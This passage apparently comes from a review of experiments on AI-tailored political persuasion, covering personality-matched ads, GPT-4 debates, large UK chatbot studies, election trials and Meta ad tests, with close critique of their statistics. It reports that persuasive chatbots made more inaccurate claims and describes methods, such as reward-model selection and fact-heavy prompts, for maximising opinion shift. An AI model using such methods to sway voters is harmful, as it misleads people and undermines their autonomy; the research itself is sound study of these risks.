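The analysis measured mismatch as the distance between a person's openness and the advertisement's openness score, both in standard deviations. Each additional standard deviation of mismatch lowered the rating by 0.07 points among 440 participants, and by 0.08 points when the researchers repeated the study with 804.

They then asked GPT-3 and ChatGPT to rewrite the advertisements for people high and low in openness, and tested each model's versions on about 800 people. With GPT-3, each standard deviation of mismatch lowered ratings by only 0.01 points, which was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.057). With ChatGPT, it lowered them by 0.03 points (P < 0.001). ChatGPT was probably better at the task, since its two versions differed much more in their openness scores, but its prompt had an extra instruction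 to make the text slightly more persuasive to the intended readers. The researchers tested only the ten pairs from each model whose versions differed most, so a campaign that used everything the model wrote might see a smaller effect.

Simchon and colleagues call their effects rather small but argue that they would add up across an electorate. In a simulation of 100,000 people, replacing an advertisement of median mismatch with a perfectly matched one "persuaded" 2,490 more people, meaning that their rating of the advertisement passed the midpoint of the scale. They compare this number with the margins that decide elections, but the comparison is not justified because the simulation does not include votes or opinions about policy.

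### Ratings and opinion change

How much these results matter for politics depends on how well perceived persuasiveness predicts opinion change. Simchon and colleagues defend the use of ratings by citing a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between people's ratings of messages and their attitudes or intentions, which means that ratings account for about 17% of the variation in those outcomes.

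In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) describe a more specific objection, namely that a correlation across people between ratings and opinion change doesn't show that the higher-rated message changes more minds. If trusting people rate every advertisement highly and also change their minds easily, ratings and opinion change will be correlated, but the ratings won't help in choosing between two advertisements. In response, Carrella and colleagues cite a randomized study of anti-vaping advertisements, in which those that people found more persuasive at the start did more to reduce their susceptibility to vaping later.

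Ratings may be a poor way to evaluate tailoring, even if they usually work. A liberal may rate a speech about climate and fairness highly because it expresses what she already thinks, in which case it can do little to change her mind. Study 3c by Matz and colleagues gives some reason for this worry. Matching improved ratings of both the iPhone advertisements and the climate speeches, but its effects on what people would pay or donate were close to zero (β = 0.04 and 0.08). Those estimates are imprecise, and Matz and colleagues suggest that a larger sample or repeated exposure might reveal an effect on spending. Still, participants only had to name an amount, so this was a fairly easy test of whether their preference for matched messages would affect anything besides ratings.

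### Whether a warning removes the advantage

Carrella and colleagues tested a possible defense against personality tailoring. They imagined a browser extension that compares an advertisement with the user's personality and displays a warning when the match is suspiciously close. In two of their three studies, the warning said that the advertisement "appears to be written in a style tailored to appeal to you". Participants had to close the warning to see the advertisement beneath it.

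The researchers chose participants from the top and bottom 30% of openness scores so that they could clearly tell which advertisements suited each person. Each participant rated fifteen real political advertisements from the same Facebook collection: five mismatched, five matched, and five matched with a warning. The table gives the differences in points on a five-point scale. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how much of the advantage disappeared when people saw the warning.

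| Study | People | Advantage of matched ads | Reduction with a warning | Share of advantage removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 666 | 0.215 | 0.026 | 12% |
| 2a | 432 | 0.149 | 0.033 | 22% |
| 2b | 669 | 0.171 | 0.063 | 37% |

The matched advertisements had a significant advantage in all three studies, while the warning had a significant effect only in study 2b (P = 0.046). Carrella and colleagues dismiss that effect because it passed an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is small enough to ignore, in this case below 0.126 points. But the whole advantage of matching was only 0.149 to 0.215 points, so a warning could remove well over half of it and still count as having no practical effect. The data support the title's claim that warnings do not eliminate the advantage, but they are weaker evidence that warnings do nothing, particularly since the estimated effect in all three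 studies was a small reduction.

This warning may also have worked less well than one on a real platform would. Participants knew that the researchers had taken their personality scores from surveys they had agreed to answer, which is less intrusive than inferring personality from browsing. Some may even have taken the warning as confirmation that the advertisement was right for them. Carrella and colleagues measured only ratings, so they could not see whether a warning makes people less likely to click on or share an advertisement.

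In study 1b, Matz and colleagues told some participants that GPT-3 had written the advertisements, and others that it had also tailored them to different personalities. Neither disclosure significantly changed how strongly people preferred the advertisement that matched their personality.

### The dispute over the Oxford experiment

Teeny and Matz responded to the Oxford null result in a 2024 letter. According to Hackenburg and Margetts's reply, the letter mainly argues that a null result was to be expected because GPT-4 had barely personalized its messages and because "simple sociodemographics" such as age and party are a weak basis for tailoring compared with rich psychological characteristics.

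Hackenburg and Margetts concede the argument about weak personalization, which fits their data. Their experiment therefore cannot show how a thoroughly tailored message would perform, but it does show what a campaign gets by giving GPT-4 a list of attributes and asking it to tailor. Prompt length cannot fully explain the weak personalization, since Matz and colleagues got visibly different advertisements from a single sentence. Perhaps a trait such as "disorganized and careless" provides clearer guidance on what to write than an age and an occupation do.

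The argument about demographics is less convincing. Hackenburg and Margetts call it puzzling, because decades of political science have linked party, race, age and gender to political attitudes and to how people receive messages. The 2024 personality studies also offer some evidence against it. Political ideology alone predicted which climate appeals people preferred (β = 0.22) about as well as the moral foundations with significant effects (0.17 to 0.25). In the Oxford experiment, the attributes GPT-4 received included party and ideology.

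Matz and colleagues planned to give ChatGPT each person's full personality profile in study 4. They dropped the idea because the model wrote separate sentences for openness, extraversion and conscientiousness instead of one coherent message for a person with all three scores.

Hackenburg and Margetts add that campaigns hold and commonly use demographic data, while psychological data is harder to obtain. This makes their experiment more relevant to existing campaigns, but it doesn't show that demographics are the better basis for a message. Campaigns could estimate personality from online behavior, as the 2017 Facebook studies did with Likes, so the difference in access may shrink.

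The Oxford result deserves more weight on whether tailoring changes political opinions, mainly because the experiment measured attitudes, while the personality studies mostly collected ratings and stated spending. The personality studies also never compared their political messages with generic ones. But the Oxford experiment didn't test personality tailoring, so it doesn't settle whether that would change opinions. The two groups tailored messages to different data and measured different outcomes, so their studies can't show which difference explains the conflicting results. To find out, researchers would have to tailor political messages to each kind of data and measure opinions both times.

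### Debating GPT-4

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, used demographic data and measured opinions, and still reported a large benefit from personalization. They recruited 900 Americans through Prolific for ten-minute written debates against GPT-4 or another participant. The 30 propositions ranged from whether to keep the penny to whether the government should pay everyone a basic income. The researchers randomly assigned each person a side to argue, regardless of their own views.

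In half of the debates, the opponent also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers divided the propositions into three levels by how strongly people tend to feel about them. Each of the two kinds of opponent debated with and without the personal data at all three levels, which made twelve conditions of 50 debates each.

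The debates followed a simplified competitive format, with an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion. The prompts appear in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study with 820 participants. The researchers limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences per stage. When it had personal data, they told it to use the data "astutely" without mentioning them, and marked political orientation as important.

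Participants rated their agreement with the proposition on a five-point scale before and after the debate. The researchers estimated how each kind of opponent changed the odds that a participant would end up closer to the opponent's side. The comparison group in every row of the table is people who debated a human who had no personal data about them.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% interval | P |
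|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | <0.01 |
| GPT-4 without data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 0.30 |
| Human with data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 0.38 |

The 81.2% therefore combines two differences. It compares an AI that had personal data with a human who did not, so part of it may come from GPT-4 being a better debater than the average participant. To isolate personalization, we need to compare GPT-4 with data and GPT-4 without it. Salvi and colleagues report that this difference was significant (P = 0.04) but give neither its size nor an interval. Both can be worked out approximately from their figures:

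Ratio of the odds ≈ 1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49

Standard error of its logarithm ≈ ln(1.49) / 2.05 ≈ 0.19

95% interval ≈ exp(0.40 ± 1.96 × 0.19) ≈ 1.02 to 2.17

Here 2.05 is the number of standard errors corresponding to a P value of 0.04. Personal data raised GPT-4's odds by about 49%, with an interval from about 2% to 117%, so the benefit could be very large or almost nothing. Each of these two groups had only 150 participants, and this was one of several comparisons the researchers could make between their conditions. If they had corrected for just two comparisons in the usual way, the significance threshold would have been 0.025 and this result would not have been significant.

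Effects also look larger in odds than in probabilities. If 30% of people would end up above a given point on the scale after debating a human, an 81.2% increase in the odds raises that share to about 44%, an increase of 14 points. Salvi and colleagues also give the more intuitive figure that when personalized GPT-4 and a human were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. Gizmodo's *AI Gets Really Good at Debating When It Knows Who You Are* turned this into the different claim that GPT-4 was "64.4% more persuasive". Converting odds to a win rate in the same way, GPT-4 with data would beat GPT-4 without it about 60% of the time, ties aside.

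Researchers have misread the numbers too. In their October 2026 preprint, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues mention the human comparison in the introduction. But in calculating their sample size, they treat the figure as an 81.2% increase in the probability of persuasion from personalization. This confuses odds with probability and credits personalization with the whole gap between GPT-4 and humans. They convert the figure to a standardized effect of 0.33, but comparing GPT-4 with and without personalization gives about 0.22, an effect that takes more than twice as many people to detect. The mistake matters less for their conclusions, because they personalized the texts from every model and did not test personalization itself. In their experiment, GPT-4's personalized texts changed attitudes no more than a neutral text did.

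The average changes in opinion give a more modest picture of the debates. In the 2024 version of the study, people who debated another human moved 0.22 points away from their opponent's side on the five-point scale, while people who debated personalized GPT-4 moved 0.14 points toward it. Movement away from human opponents thus accounts for most of the gap between the two groups. Participants probably moved away because they wrote their own argument before reading their opponent's and persuaded themselves. The reported spread of the answers gives an interval of about −0.05 to +0.33 for GPT-4's 0.14 points, so it isn't clear that even personalized GPT-4 won people over on average. The experiment also had no control group that skipped the debate.

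It is also unclear how the data helped. Salvi and colleagues found no meaningful differences in style between the texts GPT-4 wrote with personal data and those it wrote without. They suspect that GPT-4 raised different issues when it had the data, but they did not establish this. If they are right, that would help explain why the Brigham Young messages did not benefit from tailoring, since their arguments hardly changed from reader to reader.

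The debates also bear on the dispute between the Oxford researchers and Teeny and Matz. If six basic attributes did make GPT-4 more persuasive, simple demographics can be useful for tailoring, and the Oxford null result needs another explanation. The conversational format may be one, as Hackenburg had expected, but these conversations were short, with at most six sentences from GPT-4. Chance could also plausibly explain much of the difference. Later chatbot experiments in the UK estimated the effect of personalization with far more participants.

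The random assignment of sides further limits what the study can show about campaigns. Some participants had to argue against their own opinion, so GPT-4 was defending what they already believed. Salvi and colleagues repeated their analysis with only the human opponents who had argued for their own view, and personalized GPT-4 still did better than humans. This answers the objection that the human debaters were insincere, but it doesn't show how well GPT-4 persuades people who disagree with it. Its advantage over humans was not significant on the propositions people feel most strongly about (+64.2%, P = 0.14), although the smaller sample makes that estimate very uncertain.

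### Replies that use the conversation

Personalization can also draw on what a person has just said. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) used Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, to generate replies to 128 toxic comments from political communities on Reddit. Counterspeech challenges a hateful or insulting comment without removing it. The researchers gave the model earlier messages from the same thread, the user's past comments or a summary of them, but no demographic data. In some versions, they also trained it further on Reddit conversations or examples of counterspeech.

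The researchers tried 36 combinations and had nearly 4,800 people judge replies from seven of them. These bystanders estimated whether a reply would persuade the author of the toxic comment to be more civil. Judges who saw only the comment and the reply rated replies based on both the thread and the user's past comments significantly higher than generic ones. When other judges also saw the context, only replies based on the thread alone had a significant advantage on this question, so the user's history added no consistent benefit.

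All four versions with further training did worse than the generic replies, although three of them also used the person's past comments. Many of their replies no longer included a request for the author to behave differently, and some were toxic themselves. Length may again have contributed to the result. The generic replies averaged 56 tokens (words or pieces of words), those based on the thread and the user's history averaged 74, and those from the four versions with further training averaged 12 to 19.

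The advantage of contextualized replies is therefore real but limited to what bystanders expected to happen. Cima and colleagues point to an earlier field experiment by Bär and colleagues that measured what hateful users did next. In that experiment, AI replies adapted to the hateful post sometimes increased toxicity, while a generic warning reduced later hateful posts.

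## Chatbot conversations: the UK experiments that compared personalization with other methods

The debates with GPT-4 were too small to show how much personal data helps. Researchers from several universities and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, have since run much larger experiments. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared personalization with several other ways of making a chatbot persuasive in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025. The team included both researchers behind the Oxford experiment, and Ben Tappin and David Rand, who had worked on the pretested videos.

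### How the experiments worked

Between December 2024 and May 2025, the team ran three studies with UK adults from Prolific. They collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with three statements about a political issue and explained their view in their own words. Those in the treatment groups then chatted with one of 19 language models, which argued for a position set in advance, and everyone answered the same questions again. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

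The models argued for 707 positions on subjects from housing to national security, with a balance of liberal and conservative stances. The Oxford result differed greatly between its four issues, whereas an average over hundreds of positions depends much less on which ones the researchers chose.

### Three ways to use personal data

In study 1, the researchers added the participant's initial score and their written explanation of it to the model's prompt. This method used prior opinions but no demographics.

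In study 2, the researchers fine-tuned some models (trained them further) on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from study 1. About half of these conversations came with personal data. The data covered the score and the explanation, as well as each participant's age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI and confidence in their opinion, and how important the issue was to them.

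Studies 2 and 3 also used a reward model, a second model that predicts how far a reply will shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model selected the one it predicted would be most persuasive. In a random half of these conversations, the reward model used the participant's full set of personal data, including demographics, to make the selection.

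None of the three methods used demographics alone, so the experiments cannot isolate the effect of age or party. The reward model's use of information about the reader was also limited, because it could only choose among the twelve drafts it received. If those drafts all made much the same argument, data on the reader's age would hardly help.

### A gain of less than half a point

Across all methods and studies, personalization added 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method added more than 1 point in any study. The table compares this with the effects of the other changes that Hackenburg and colleagues tested.

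| Change | Gain (pp) | 95% interval or P |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of its 200-word message | +3.60 | P < 0.001 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | P < 0.001 |
| Conversation with GPT-4o instead of its 200-word message | +2.94 | P < 0.001 |
| Reward model added to open models | +2.32 | P < 0.001 |
| Instruction to supply information instead of a basic prompt | +2.29 | 1.84 to 2.75 |
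| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Reward model added to companies' own finished models | +0.63 | P = 0.003 |
| Personalization | +0.43 | 0.22 to 0.64 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | +0.26 | P = 0.230 |

The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points, and personalization contributed about a twentieth of that. The gap between the two versions of GPT-4o was eight times as large as the gain from personalization, though they probably had the same scale and differed in their post-training.

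The UK result also helps explain the earlier null results. Its standard error, calculated from the interval, is about 0.11 points, roughly a tenth of the Oxford experiment's. The Oxford and Brigham Young experiments could easily have missed a benefit of 0.43 points. If the benefit is about as small in debates, the true advantage is probably near the bottom of the wide range that Salvi and colleagues estimated.

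Hackenburg had expected tailoring to be more useful in conversation, but the experiments compare personalization with an unusually strong alternative. A chatbot without a profile can still respond to what the participant writes, and by the third or fourth turn the participant may have revealed the objection it has to answer. Some of the advantage of conversation over a fixed message could therefore come from fitting the argument to the person. The experiments don't separate this from the simpler explanation that a nine-minute chat contains more arguments than a 200-word message.

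Two of the eight prompts involved something close to tailoring: one instructed the model to connect its position to the participant's core moral values, and the other to draw out the participant's views at length before arguing. Both did significantly worse than a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that people might use these techniques better than language models do. Still, the moral-values result fits poorly with the personality studies, in which people preferred climate appeals that matched their moral values.

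### More claims, less accuracy

The most persuasive prompt instructed the model to present plenty of facts and evidence. To see why it worked, the researchers used GPT-4o to count the checkable claims in each conversation, and confirmed on a sample that its counts tracked those of professional fact-checkers. Prompts that produced more claims were also more persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.30 points, so the effect of personalization was about the same size as the gain associated with one and a half extra claims. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt, compared with fewer than 10 with the other prompts.

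The researchers randomized the prompts, though, not the number of claims, and a prompt that asks for evidence may also change the tone or order of the arguments. The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, but with only eight prompts, its interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99. The pattern also recurred elsewhere, which is better evidence of a link. The reward model, for instance, raised both persuasion and the number of claims in open models, and did little for either in most companies' models.

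The more persuasive conversations were also less accurate. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated 81% of claims as more accurate than not. For the March 2025 GPT-4o, the share was 78% under other prompts and 62% under the information prompt. GPT-4.5's share also fell under the information prompt, from 70% to 56% in study 2 and from 82% to 72% in study 3. The newer GPT-4o was much more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

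False claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one large model to make up information, its claims became slightly less accurate, but it did not become more persuasive. The false claims more likely appeared because a model that has to produce many facts runs out of good ones.

The researchers also estimated how much a campaign could shift opinion by combining all these methods. They used a machine-learning model to select the 500 conversations whose mix of model, training, prompt and personalization should persuade most. These moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. They averaged 22.5 claims each, of which 30% were inaccurate, while the average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. Personalization probably accounts for little of the difference.

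A campaign could benefit from the reward model even if it used a small language model. The preprint *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reward model raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 to 9 points, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

### From points on a scale to votes

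A gain of 0.43 points is a change in average agreement, not the percentage of people who changed sides. That average could come from ten people in every 1,000 moving 43 points each while the rest didn't move, and several of those ten might then switch from opposing a policy to supporting it. It could also come from everyone moving by less than half a point, in which case almost nobody would switch. Someone who changes their mind about a policy may also keep voting for the same party.

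A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in study 1 retained 36% to 42% of the original shift. If the extra effect of personalization fades at the same rate, less than a fifth of a point remains after a month.

The participants were not a representative sample of the UK, but weighting them to match the population by age, sex and education made no substantive difference to the results. Hackenburg and colleagues are more concerned that few voters may choose to have long, information-heavy conversations with a campaign's chatbot, which were the most persuasive kind in their experiments.

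### The election experiments

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) asked directly about candidates and votes in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* in the same week of December 2025. In the US experiment, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump and tailored its arguments to their stated political preferences (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). These conversations moved support by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale.

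The effect on stated vote choice was similar or a little smaller. Participants who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were 2.1 points more likely than before to say they would vote for Harris, and those who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot were 1.4 points more likely to say they would vote for Trump. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than 1 point. But participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effects may differ in a real campaign.

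Personalization at first seemed to be the main reason for these results. Lin and colleagues classified the chatbots' messages by 27 strategies and examined which ones were associated with larger shifts in opinion. According to *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), personalization was the most effective.

That analysis could not show cause and effect, because the researchers had not randomly assigned the strategies. A participant who writes openly about their concerns gives the chatbot more to personalize with, and may also be easier to persuade. A referee in *Peer Review File, Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025) also called the evidence on strategies correlational and asked for an experiment that varied them.

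In the Polish experiment, conducted before the presidential election of May 2025, Lin and colleagues randomly assigned people to the usual chatbot or to versions without personalization, without facts or without specifics. With the usual chatbot, support for Rafał Trzaskowski was 9.5 points higher among people whose chatbot argued for him than among those whose chatbot argued for his rival, Karol Nawrocki. The corresponding gain for Nawrocki was 6.3 points. Neither effect was significantly smaller without personalization.

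This result removes the apparent evidence for a large benefit but provides little evidence for or against a small one. The interval for the 9.5-point effect alone runs from 4.5 to 14.4, and the difference between two such effects is even less certain. The Polish data were too imprecise to detect a gain as small as the 0.43 points in the UK.

One Polish result favored personalization. Among Trzaskowski's supporters, the usual chatbot arguing for him raised their stated likelihood of voting by 4.4 points, relative to one arguing for Nawrocki. Without personalization, this effect was 5.2 points weaker (P = 0.016), so it vanished. Nawrocki's supporters showed no such benefit. Removing the specifics also weakened the effect, by 6.0 points, as did removing the facts, by 3.6, though the latter difference was not quite significant. Because every alternative did worse by a similar amount, the group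 with the usual chatbot may have scored unusually high by chance. Another possible explanation is that tailored messages are better at getting supporters to vote than at winning over opponents.

Facts had a clearer effect in Canada, at least for one candidate. The chatbot that supported the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, raised the share who said they would vote for him by 7.2 points when it could use facts and by 2.5 points when it could not. For the chatbot that supported his Liberal opponent, Mark Carney, avoiding facts made no significant difference.

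### Beating expert humans without a profile

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the UK researchers Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how persuasive a chatbot could be using information alone. They compared newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The humans included ordinary Prolific workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for time to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

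In the three studies of political attitudes, every model received the information prompt from the 2025 experiments. The researchers do not mention including a participant profile in the prompts or testing a personalized condition. The models nevertheless shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than the canvassers. The debaters then received about eight hours of coaching, during which they could practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Afterwards they shifted opinion by 9.7 points, which was still 4.1 points less than the AI.

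The AI lost its lead when the researchers limited its replies to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Its usual replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Under these limits, the AI did as well as the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to +1.6), and the number of claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the human and AI groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

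Shorter messages differ from longer ones in more than their claims. Participants also enjoyed the restricted AI less and felt less understood, but the largest drops were in how strong they found its arguments and how much they felt they had learned.

The researchers suggest several reasons why many claims might persuade. One is that the more arguments a person hears, the more likely they are to hear the one that suits them. A demographic profile therefore has less to add when a chatbot makes 37 claims and can cover several arguments than when a campaign sends a single short message and has to guess which argument to use.

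The results by subgroup fit this idea. The researchers used 14 demographic, political and psychological characteristics to divide participants into 49 groups, and the AI had a significant advantage over humans in 45 of them. So one set of instructions worked on very different people. But the models all used the same strategy, so another approach might have worked even better on some of them.

The human persuaders' accounts also provide no evidence that fitting the argument to the listener helped. They said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or open questions than on facts in 71% of their conversations, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the others. Because the persuaders chose their own approach, those who relied on facts may have differed in other ways.

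Most of the AI's effect had disappeared when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. It had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 points, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

### Two experiments with GPT-5.4 that disagree

Yazan and colleagues tested personalization on a subject nobody could already have an opinion about. They told 407 people in the UK about Harborview, a fictional city planning a flood barrier, and the budget that experts recommended to cover the project's risks. GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks. It used the same prewritten arguments with everyone but varied the presentation. For some participants, it drew analogies from their work, studies or hobbies and told them it was doing so. For some, it used a warm tone, with praise and emojis.

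The neutral assistant that didn't tailor its explanations reduced confidence in the experts the most. Tailoring alone made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive on a 100-point scale (P = 0.033), and warmth alone reduced its persuasiveness by a similar amount. The assistant that was both warm and tailored was about as persuasive as the neutral one (a nonsignificant difference of 3.6 points). Neither warmth nor tailoring detectably affected the final decision. In every group, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the budget later rejected it.

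The size of tailoring's negative effect is uncertain. With a standard error of 3.3 points, it could be anywhere from a fraction of a point to more than 13. The effect may also come from padding, since the tailored answers were about 21 words longer and material such as a gardening analogy adds no information about a flood budget. When the researchers adjusted for length and readability, the separate effects of tailoring and warmth were no longer significant, although that adjustment may also remove part of tailoring's own effect. The tailoring was also much more obvious than in the Oxford experiment.

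In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), by contrast, personal data had a large effect. The researchers asked 240 people to rank three real but anonymized pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with GPT-5.4 and rank them again. For half of the participants, the model received a profile with their age group, gender, ethnicity, education, occupation, location, income, household and values, and had to tie every reply to a fact about the participant's life. Of the participants with a profile, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of those without one. The profile also roughly doubled the odds of moving further toward the model's ranking (interval 1.23 to 3.38).

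Of these chatbot experiments, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of demographics. The model had each participant's initial ranking and reasons in both conditions, so the profile was the only new information, although it mixed demographics with values. Rahman and colleagues assigned the model one of the six possible rankings in advance, whatever the person's circumstances, so it was not simply giving people better advice and could use the same income or age to argue for opposite choices. Participants noticed the personalization and felt more influenced, but did not rate the AI as more trustworthy or more correct.

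The two experiments used the same model and subjects on which people had no firm opinion, but they used personal facts differently. One mentioned a person's hobby only to illustrate an argument about flooding. The other used income and age, which gave people a reason to prefer one stock because they affect how much risk an investor can take and for how long. If that explains the difference in results, demographic tailoring should help most in politics when a policy affects the person directly, as a pension reform affects a 61-year-old. Nobody has tested this in a chatbot experiment as large as the UK studies. A voter with a settled view on pensions would probably be harder to persuade than someone ranking unfamiliar stocks.

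### Personalization over repeated conversations

People who use a chatbot every day give it far more information than a survey does. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot started afresh each day, another's had summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third's had a profile that drew on a long survey about demographics, personality, life events and hobbies. The chatbots gave advice and did not try to change anyone's political views, so the trial measures trust and influence more generally.

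Participants clearly noticed the personalization, but it did not make them feel closer to the chatbot or find it more competent. Those feelings grew from day to day in all three groups. Personalization also did not lead people to accept a greater number of impossible suggestions in a final test. Akbulut and colleagues cite an earlier trial with similar results, in which giving a chatbot access to past conversations did not make it more appealing but did lead people to see the chatbot more as a friend than a tool.

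On the first day, both personalized groups were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice than the group without personalization, by about 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that people may find it intrusive when a chatbot seems to know them too soon. But on that day the chatbot with memory had only its instructions on how to personalize, because it had nothing to remember yet. Those instructions may have made its advice less welcome. GPT-4's extra instructions could have had a similar effect in the Oxford experiment. Over the following days, the gap narrowed somewhat for the group with survey profiles.

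Participants in all groups revealed more about themselves each day, but the number of disclosures rose faster among those whose chatbot could remember earlier conversations. Those participants did not report sharing more than the other groups did.

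## Tests outside surveys: advertisements on Meta and comments on Reddit

Paid participants read whatever researchers show them, so most of the experiments so far could not test whether tailoring helps a message get attention. Two teams have tried AI tailoring on people who did not know they were in a study, one by buying advertisements on Meta's platforms and the other by secretly posting comments on Reddit.

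### Advertisements for a hiking article

In the 2026 conference paper *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues promoted a newspaper article to people in the UK. They began with 20 nonpolitical articles from *The Guardian* and had GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1 write advertisements aimed at women, men, adults aged 18 to 24 and adults aged 55 or over.

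The models' first attempts were uneven. Some addressed the audience directly and others showed no clear tailoring, and more detailed prompts hardly helped. The researchers therefore sorted the attempts into three strategies and asked for each one separately:

- linguistic tailoring changes the tone or names the group, as in "Men, conquer Europe's toughest trek!";
- conceptual tailoring adds themes that are not in the article, such as nostalgia for older readers;
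- contextual tailoring picks out parts of the article that should suit the group, such as physical challenge for men and scenery for women.

This produced 780 advertisements, including generic ones. GPT-4o scored them, mainly for persuasiveness, and the researchers ran the best ones for a single article about the GR20, a mountain trail in Corsica. Each audience received five versions with the same photograph: three tailored, one generic and one without text. Each version ran for three days with a budget of €20 a day and reached about 480 to 820 people. The table gives the share of people reached who liked, commented on, shared or saved each version.

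| Audience | Image only | Generic | Linguistic | Conceptual | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 26% | 21% | 27% | 26% | 25% |
| Men | 21% | 22% | 20% | 24% | 21% |
| Aged 18–24 | 24% | 20% | 26% | 22% | 21% |
| Aged 55+ | 13% | 19% | 14% | 20% | 19% |

Averaged over the four audiences, the tailored advertisements had an engagement rate of 22.1% and the generic one 20.5%. Calculated from these rounded rates, the 95% interval for the 1.6-point gap is about −0.3 to +3.4 points. The test therefore found no clear benefit from tailoring, but it does not rule out a relative improvement of up to a sixth. The photograph alone did as well as the generic advertisement, at 21.0%, so people were probably reacting mostly to the picture, which left the wording little chance to make a difference.

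El Fraihi and colleagues also report no general benefit, but their statistical model compares each version with the bare photograph, not with the generic text. The model also lets the effects vary by age and gender, so the coefficients they read as averages are in fact the effects for younger men, the model's reference group. The model's clearest result is that linguistic tailoring worked less well on older users than on younger ones (P = 0.004). The table shows a similar pattern, with linguistic tailoring 6 points ahead of the generic text among women and among young adults, but 5 points behind among people aged 55 or over, whose version began "Fellow adventurers (55+)". Each of these gaps would be statistically significant if tested alone, but none would remain so after a standard correction for the twelve possible comparisons between tailored and generic versions.

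For every audience, the cheapest tailored advertisement cost one to three cents less per engagement than the generic one, which cost 12 to 15 cents.

The researchers then showed the four written versions to about 800 people on Prolific, 200 from each audience. About 42% of men, 42% of women and 37% of young adults found the generic text the most appealing, well ahead of any single tailored version. Yet on Meta, the generic advertisement had the lowest engagement rate of the five among women and young adults. People aged 55 or over preferred the conceptual version themselves but thought people like them would prefer the linguistic one, which did poorly with their age group.

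The engagement rates are too imprecise to prove the survey answers wrong, and the survey participants compared four texts side by side, which people do not do on Instagram. But a strong preference in a survey can apparently fail to produce a visible difference on a platform, which is a problem for the personality studies that relied on ratings.

### Who saw the advertisements

Tailoring had its clearest effect on whom Meta's algorithm showed the advertisements to. In a separate test, El Fraihi and colleagues limited the audience only to the UK and left the rest of the targeting to the algorithm. They ran each version as 30 identical sets of advertisements for 12 hours, with €10 per set. The table gives the median share of the relevant group among the people reached.

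| Written for | Share measured | Image only | Linguistic | Conceptual | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Men | 62.7% | 64.2% | 62.4% | 61.9% |
| Women | Men | 62.7% | 54.4% | 58.9% | 58.7% |
| Aged 18–24 | Aged 18–24 | 40.9% | 41.1% | 45.7% | 49.1% |
| Aged 55+ | Aged 55+ | 14.1% | 8.1% | 7.9% | 14.7% |

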